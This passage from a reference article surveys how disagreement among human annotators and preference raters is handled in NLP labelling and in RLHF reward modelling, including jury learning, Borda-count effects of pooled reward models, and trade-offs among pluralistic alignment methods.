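A model with one head per annotator has no head for someone who has labelled nothing, and training thousands of heads would take a lot of compute. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues suggest grouping annotators who tend to agree and giving each group a head. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) takes up this approach. Combining the labels within each group would still override annotators who disagree with the rest of their group.

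Another solution is to represent each annotator with an embedding, a short list of numbers that the model learns along with its other parameters. One shared network then combines the text with the embedding to predict that person's answer. Xu and Jurgens (2026) conclude in *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of more than 110 works, that embeddings, unlike separate heads, can handle thousands of annotators with few labels each.

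### Choosing whose view counts

Predicting individual answers does not settle how to combine them. Two methods replace the simple majority with a deliberate choice. Both use a dataset in which about 17,000 people in the United States rated social media comments from 0 (not toxic) to 4, with five ratings per comment.

In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) predict how members of the group that a comment targets would rate it, because those members bear the harm and probably have the most relevant experience. One language model identifies the groups the comment could hurt. Another predicts an annotator's rating from the comment and a short description of the annotator's demographics and survey answers. The system then collects the predictions for annotators in the targeted group.

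Its predictions of the targeted group's average rating were off by 0.59 points, compared with 0.76 for a model given only the text. Its weakest step is identifying the group. When the researchers checked 100 comments by hand, the system had identified exactly the right groups for 58% and at least some of the right groups for 81%. For the remaining 19%, it would base its prediction on the wrong people's ratings or on nobody's.

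Annotators' opinions were again useful alongside demographics. A model given the text and only the annotator's race, social media use and view of whether toxic posts are a problem had an average error of 0.79 on individual ratings, the same as a model given the full demographic profile. With the text alone the error was 0.88, and adding only race did not reduce it.

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets whoever runs the system choose whose judgments it uses. A moderator specifies the makeup of a twelve-person jury, for example six women and six men. The model uses embeddings for annotators and their groups to predict how each annotator in the dataset would rate a new comment. The system then draws 100 random juries that fit the specification, averages the twelve predicted ratings on each jury, and returns the median of those averages.

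Suppose a comment counts as toxic if its average rating is above 1, and the model predicts a rating of 0.5 for every member of one group and 1.2 for every member of another. If each group has six seats, the average is 0.85 and the comment does not count as toxic. If the stricter group has nine of the twelve seats, the average rises to 1.025 and the comment counts as toxic. The system can search for the smallest change of seats that would reverse a verdict, so moderators can see how much the verdict depends on the composition they chose.

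Jury learning predicted individual ratings with an average error of 0.61, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier. The error for Black annotators fell from 1.12 to 0.65, the largest improvement for any racial group that Gordon and colleagues list. They also asked online moderators to design juries, and analysed sixteen of these juries. The share of non-white jurors was 2.9 times that in the original data, and the juries' verdicts differed from the standard classifier's on 13.6% of comments. Some of those differences may come from the more accurate model rather than the new juries, because the comparison changed both.

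Both methods depend on a judgement about whose views should count, and neither proves that judgement right. Fleisig and colleagues build in the judgement that targeted groups deserve particular weight, while Gordon and colleagues leave the choice to the user. Gordon and colleagues warn that a jury of racists would produce a racist classifier, and they propose that organisations publish the composition of their juries so that other people can object.

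### Dissenters are harder to predict

These methods can represent a minority view only if they predict it correctly. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports on the Learning with Disagreements competition, in which teams predicted soft labels and individual annotators' answers. The four datasets covered sarcasm, irony, paraphrases and logical inference. On individual answers, only four teams ranked above a baseline that always gives the most common answer.

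On the irony dataset, which had 506 annotators, the best system got 28.9% of individual answers wrong and the baseline 31.6%. No other team did significantly better than the baseline. On the inference dataset, which had four annotators, the best system cut the error rate from 34.5% to 12.4%, but it also used the annotators' written explanations, which the irony dataset lacked. Predicting individual answers seems to work much better for a few well-documented annotators than for a large crowd.

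The winning team found that examples of an annotator's earlier answers helped far more than demographics, which made almost no difference. Another team, using a smaller model, did benefit from nationality and ethnicity. Every annotator in the test data had also appeared in the training data, so the competition did not show how well any system would predict a new annotator's answers.

In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 15 algorithms, including the multi-task design, on 46 English datasets to see which annotators' answers the models predicted poorly. For each annotator, they calculated how often other people gave a different answer to the same text. Predictions were worse for annotators who disagreed more with others. An increase of one standard deviation in disagreement was associated with an increase of 0.025 in squared error,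 where the largest possible error is 1. For a model giving yes-or-no answers, that would mean about 2.5 more mistakes per 100 predictions.

Models that learn from individual annotators tend to be least accurate for the people whom a majority vote overrules most often. A developer could therefore replace the vote with predicted individual views and still misrepresent the minority. However, this does not show that a coherent minority view is hard to learn, because careless annotators also disagree often and no model can predict random clicks.

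The number of labels a person had contributed made no significant difference, which weakens the objection that these methods fail people who contributed few. But every annotator had at least one training label, and the analysis did not test whether more labels help dissenters. With little data on someone, a model may predict the typical answer, which is good enough for typical annotators.

Lowmanstone and colleagues advise dataset creators who want better performance to write guidelines that increase agreement. Such guidelines would raise scores partly because there would be less disagreement to predict.

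### When one rule must apply

Some projects have good reason to suppress disagreement. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes descriptive annotation, in which annotators give their own views, from prescriptive annotation, in which they apply one written standard. A company enforcing a single content policy needs prescriptive labels. When its annotators disagree, either someone misapplied the policy or the policy was unclear.

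Röttger and colleagues had three groups of 20 annotators label the same 200 tweets for hate speech. Annotators who gave their personal views had a kappa of 0.20, while those with detailed guidelines reached 0.78. The third group received only a short definition of hate speech and reached 0.15, so a definition alone did not increase agreement.

Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that guidelines can disregard minority beliefs if marginalised people have no part in writing them. They reply that written guidelines are at least visible, so people can challenge them. A platform could also collect descriptive labels to learn where its users disagree before writing its rule. Röttger and colleagues object mainly to projects that choose neither approach and end up with labels that are neither a survey of opinion nor a consistent policy.

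### Errors, stereotypes and privacy

Developers who keep every label still have to find the mistakes among them. Xu and Jurgens cite research in which annotators gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks. Asking people to reconsider their answers can help. For the inference dataset in the Learning with Disagreements competition, annotators explained their labels and later judged whether each label and explanation was valid. Researchers can also include control questions that all reasonable people would answer the same way. Neither check will catch every misunderstanding, because someone who consistently misreads the instructions may stand by their answers.

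Inferring people's views from their demographic group is another danger. When Gordon and colleagues removed annotators' identities from their model and left only their groups, the average error rose from 0.61 to 0.81. The standard classifier's error was 0.90, so most of the model's improvement came from information about individuals. Jury learning therefore predicts each juror's label separately and shows moderators how much members of a group differ. Fleisig and colleagues recommend using predicted views to decide where to collect more labels from a community, not as a substitute for asking its members.

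Collecting information about individual annotators also creates a privacy problem. In the data that Fleisig and colleagues used, more than 91% of the distinct combinations of demographic and survey answers belonged to only one annotator. Most profiles would still be unique after names and ID numbers were deleted, and a profile may reveal someone's sexual orientation as well as their opinions about hate speech. Asking fewer questions reduces the risk but makes it harder to know whether an annotator belongs to the group a comment targets.

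The largest burden of these methods may be recruiting annotators rather than computing. Röttger and colleagues estimate that a representative picture of beliefs about a single example takes dozens of annotators, if not hundreds. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* warns that much of the annotation work could fall on minority groups, who may not get better service in return.

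## Disagreement in the preference data that trains language models

To train chatbots, developers collect preference data by asking people to pick the better of two responses to the same prompt. People disagree about these choices, as they do about toxicity labels, but a minority view can disappear at a different point in the process.

The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has three steps. First, people choose between responses. Developers then train a reward model to predict those choices by giving each response a score. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses earn high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

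Reward models commonly use the Bradley–Terry formula. If r(a) and r(b) are the rewards of two responses, the probability that someone prefers a to b is the logistic function of the difference, 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b))). This probability is 50% when the rewards are equal and about 88% when a's reward is higher by 2.

Suppose 70% of raters prefer a and 30% prefer b. The formula fits these choices when the reward gap is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The reward model keeps the split, since a gap of 0.85 converts back to 70/30. Like a soft label, though, it does not record whether the same people chose b each time.

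### Where the minority preference disappears

In the last step, developers maximise the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model has moved from its starting point. The best solution multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. If the starting model gives a and b equally often, the trained odds of a over b are (7/3)^(1/β). The table shows how often the trained model gives b.

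| Penalty β | If 30% of raters prefer b | If 49% of raters prefer b |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 49% |
| 0.5 | 15.5% | 48% |
| 0.2 | 1.4% | 45% |
| 0.1 | 0.02% | 40% |

We calculated these figures for this reference, assuming that training reaches the exact optimum. At β = 0.1, the model gives b, the response that 30% of people prefer, about once in 4,800 attempts. A chatbot that always gives its most likely response would never give b at any of these settings.

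A majority vote on labels deletes the minority's answer before training starts. In preference training, that answer is still in the data and the reward model, but optimising the language model removes it. Storing every rater's choice therefore doesn't protect a minority preference. The size of the majority also affects the result, which it doesn't in a majority vote.

### Pooled preferences and the Borda count

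Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied reward models whose input omits something that affects people's choices, such as who they are. They proved that, with unlimited data and randomly chosen pairs of responses, such a model ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often people prefer it to the alternatives, averaged over all of them. With more than two possible responses, this ranking can differ from what most people prefer.

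Suppose someone tells a chatbot about a bereavement, and the chatbot can reply in a secular, balanced or spiritual way. Sixty percent of raters rank these replies in that order, from best to worst. The other 40% rank the balanced reply first, the spiritual one second and the secular one last.

| Reply | Preferred to secular | Preferred to balanced | Preferred to spiritual | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
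| Secular | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Balanced | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Spiritual | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The balanced reply gets the highest reward, although most people prefer the secular reply to either alternative. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this as a known failure of Borda counts. The result is not obviously bad here, because everyone ranks the balanced reply first or second, while 40% rank the secular reply last.

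The result is fragile, however. If nobody had written the spiritual reply, the secular one would win by 60% to 40%. The secular majority could also make the secular reply win by falsely claiming to prefer the spiritual reply to the balanced one, which would lower the balanced reply's average to 40%. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that raters can have such an incentive to misreport their preferences.

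Comparisons also don't record how strongly people prefer one answer to another. In an example from the same paper, a college-admissions chatbot asks its users whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, American aid for low-income students. Most users are well off and would rather read something else, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. This benefits the majority slightly but harms the poorer students a great deal. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover average benefit from comparisons alone.

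Some researchers have proposed that reward models learn a distribution of rewards for each response instead of one number. A response that everyone finds mediocre and one that people either love or hate may have the same average reward, but the second has a wider spread. In one version, the model estimates a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each response. The probability of preferring response a to response b is then Φ((μₐ − μ_b) / √(σₐ² + σ_b²)), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

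They tested the idea on data from Anthropic in which some raters had chosen the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. An ordinary reward model trained on both preferred the harmful response for 25% of jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into breaking its rules. A distributional model that scored each response near the low end of its predicted range did so for 13%, but was two percentage points less accurate in judging helpfulness. The hidden difference in this test was between two sets of instructions rather than two groups of people. Scoring by the low end also protects only people who object to a response, as does flagging a conversation whenever any group's rules would flag it.

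### Who compares, and what they can choose

A majority vote requires several people to judge the same example, but preference datasets often have only one person judge each prompt. The Anthropic data has one person per prompt, with 115 people making about 169,000 comparisons. In such a dataset, people who would disagree judge different prompts, so nobody can see their disagreement directly.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) links each rating of a language model's response to a profile of the rater's background and stated values. Its 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, held 8,011 conversations with 21 models and rated the responses on a sliding scale. All of them spoke English, and the sample leaned towards white, Western and educated people.

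Kirk and colleagues tested what happens when a small panel picks one model for everyone. They repeatedly drew panels from the American participants, found each panel's highest-rated model and measured how highly other people rated it. Panels of 100 men chose worse models for the population as a whole than representative panels of 100. Panels of 100 white people appeared to choose slightly better models overall, but non-white people were worse off.

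No choice of panel could have pleased everyone. When Americans saw responses from four models, even the most popular model was their first choice only 45% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Some of the variation arises because participants chose their own conversation topics and models have different strengths.

Preference data can also miss a preference because no response on offer expresses it. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between responses selected to reflect different values, such as tradition versus secular reasoning, or security versus self-expression. The researchers gave the same prompts to 21 language models. People's choices varied widely in every country, while the models' English responses leaned towards secular and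 self-expressive values. The range of those responses covered only 41% of people's scores. The main analysis left out cases where people chose a standard chatbot response over the selected ones, so it may overstate how dissatisfied people are with ordinary responses.

Keeping every rater's choice can't capture a preference for values that none of the responses reflect. When a model generated four responses independently, at least one reflected traditional values only 15% of the time. Asking it to write four responses with diverse values raised this to 60%. The researchers then trained models towards each set of values, using a language model to simulate the raters. Models trained on the ordinary responses did little better than chance when compared with the originals, while those trained on the diverse responses won about 70–90% of comparisons.

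Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, used this approach to build a public dataset called Community Alignment. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people and records each person's choices separately. For 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same responses, so researchers can see disagreement directly. Releasing the data does not commit Meta to any particular way of resolving disagreement in its own chatbots.

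### Several acceptable answers

Asking people for one preferred response can also make them appear to disagree when they would accept either response. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to mark responses as acceptable or not, with no limit on how many they could accept. For each of 107 prompts, three participants judged the same three responses. For 85 prompts (79%), at least two of the three accepted more than one response. Choosing a single winner for these prompts would discard a response that most raters had accepted.

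Chua and colleagues argue that discarded responses often reflect cultural or historical perspectives. For example, Malaysians may date independence to 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia.

The 79% figure is not evidence that acceptance follows cultural groups, because independent judgements would produce about the same result. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 responses they judged, or 65%. If every judgement were independent and had a 65% chance of being "acceptable", at least two of three people would accept a given response 72% of the time, and at least two of the three responses would meet that standard for 80% of prompts (this reference's own calculation). Under a stricter standard, which requires all three people to accept a response, 23 prompts had more than one acceptable response, and chance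 would produce about 20. The study does show that several answers are often acceptable. Participants' written reasons sometimes refer to local culture, but the researchers assigned people to prompts at random and had too few participants to compare groups.

Chua and colleagues also report that picking a winner for each prompt made one response position look dominant. This may be mostly because of how the researchers broke ties. Response A won 57 prompts, B won 36 and C won 14, although most raters accepted each about equally often, and 44 prompts had a tie for first place. If three equally popular responses competed and every tie went to the one listed first, A would win about 56 prompts, B 31 and C 19.

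They did not train a reward model, and Bradley–Terry training would not necessarily discard the less popular response. If people choose two acceptable responses about equally often, the two receive nearly equal rewards and both can be kept.

### How raters and voting rules change a trained model

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, trained models on different people's ratings. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate, on five-point scales, 1,761 responses to prompts about gender. Each response had about three raters. They then trained seven small and medium-sized language models with direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model.

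Men had 18% lower odds than women of giving a response a higher toxicity rating. (The paper describes this as rating responses "18% less toxic", which is a different quantity.) Black participants had 44% higher odds than white participants of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness (how well a response recognises the user's feelings). Neither race nor politics had a significant effect on toxicity ratings.

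These differences carried over into the trained models, but the effects were small. On a toxicity scale from 0 to 1, models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower than models trained on men's. Training on white rather than Black participants' ratings raised the share of emotionally aware responses by 4.6 percentage points, and training on liberals' rather than conservatives' ratings raised it by 4.9. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the responses. If its scores for emotional awareness are closer to white liberals' judgments, a model trained on other people's ratings will score lower because it learned a different standard.

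How the researchers combined the ratings made a larger difference.

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| All individual ratings | −0.242 |
| Average rating | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| One rater chosen at random | −0.146 |
| Only responses on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that preserving disagreement reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting. However, using all the ratings also provided about three times as many labels, and they report no comparison with equal amounts of data. Using the average rating did nearly as well without the extra labels, although it merges the raters into one number, as a majority vote does. The average does keep some information about intensity. For example, two ratings of "neutral" and one of "strongly toxic" average to more toxic than neutral, while a majority vote discards the third rating.

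Majority voting also works poorly with three raters and five options, because all three may choose differently. The researchers broke ties at random, which may be why the vote did little better than a single rater chosen at random. The experiment is good evidence against majority voting on fine scales, but it doesn't show that each person's view has to be kept separate. Lower toxicity also doesn't show that a model represents minorities better.

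### What each remedy gives up

Researchers have proposed several alternatives to training one model on pooled preferences. MaxMin-RLHF, a 2024 method by Chakraborty and colleagues, aims to maximise the reward for the worst-off group rather than the average reward. Personalised methods learn a separate reward for each user. Other researchers want models to give a range of answers. Ali and colleagues write that a model can do this by matching the distribution of views in a population or by presenting several reasonable responses at once.

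The table compares these using the earlier example, in which 70% of people want a and 30% want b. A person counts as satisfied only when the model gives the response they want. The figures were calculated for this reference.

| Approach | How often the model gives a | Majority satisfied | Minority satisfied | Everyone satisfied, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average | Always | 100% | 0% | 70% |
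| Worst-off group first | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Match the population | 70% | 70% | 30% | 58% |
| Personalise | To those who want it | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Protecting the worst-off group reduces overall satisfaction the most in this example, and the result would be the same if the minority were 1% of users. If a third response suited both groups fairly well, this method would favour it. Someone also has to define the groups and put their rewards on a common scale, or a group that rates everything harshly will control the outcome. Like jury learning, the method can't determine whose views deserve this weight.

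Matching the population's preferences preserves the minority's share, but it gives many individuals a response they didn't want. It also preserves mistakes. If 5% of raters prefer a response because they missed a factual error, a model that matches the raters will repeat the error 5% of the time. Presenting several answers together avoids choosing one at random for each user, but it makes responses longer and requires someone to decide which views are reasonable enough to include.

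Personalisation looks best in the table because the comparison is based on the assumptions that the model knows what each user wants and that nobody else is affected. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues for personalisation by pointing to differences in style and expertise. An expert may want technical detail that would confuse a beginner, and an average of the two suits neither. The argument is strong for such cases, where one user's answer doesn't affect other users.

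The case for personalisation is weaker for contested values. Gârbacea acknowledges the risks of filter bubbles, psychological manipulation and locking users into their existing values, and proposes universal safety limits within which models may adapt. But people disagree about what is safe, so someone still has to combine their views to set the limits. Personalisation also needs data on each person. The median PRISM participant supplied 19 comparisons, and a new user has supplied none.

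### Whether recorded preferences are real

All these remedies assume that the recorded choices express preferences, but Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many may not. They draw on decades of survey research showing that people answer questions even when they have no opinion, or form an opinion on the spot that depends on the wording. A model that faithfully learned each person's answers would learn these non-opinions and effects of wording too.

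In PRISM, the same person sometimes rated nearly identical exchanges. The scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 136 of 683 such pairs, or 20%. One person gave the same chatbot greeting scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, someone rated a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor at 100 and a reworded version at 0.

Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 inconsistent ratings of identical exchanges and judged that 57% reflected no real preference. That percentage applies only to ratings they had selected for inconsistency. PRISM participants rated several responses side by side, so some scores may have changed because the competing responses were better or worse.

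In PluriHarms, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's harm judgement for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average than the other half. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret this as a sign that inconsistent answers make judgements more permissive. But the gap may also arise because people who rate almost everything near 100 have little room to be inconsistent. If so, removing inconsistent raters would shift the labels towards the strictest people and might exclude the real views of a permissive minority. The researchers say they don't yet know whether such filtering produces better reward models.

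Their evidence is a good reason not to preserve every recorded disagreement, but it doesn't justify returning to a majority vote, which gives careless and considered answers equal weight. Asking raters the same question twice would help here as it does with labels, especially if developers also vary the wording. Two raters could still each answer consistently and disagree only because one reads "helpful" as informative and the other as emotionally supportive.
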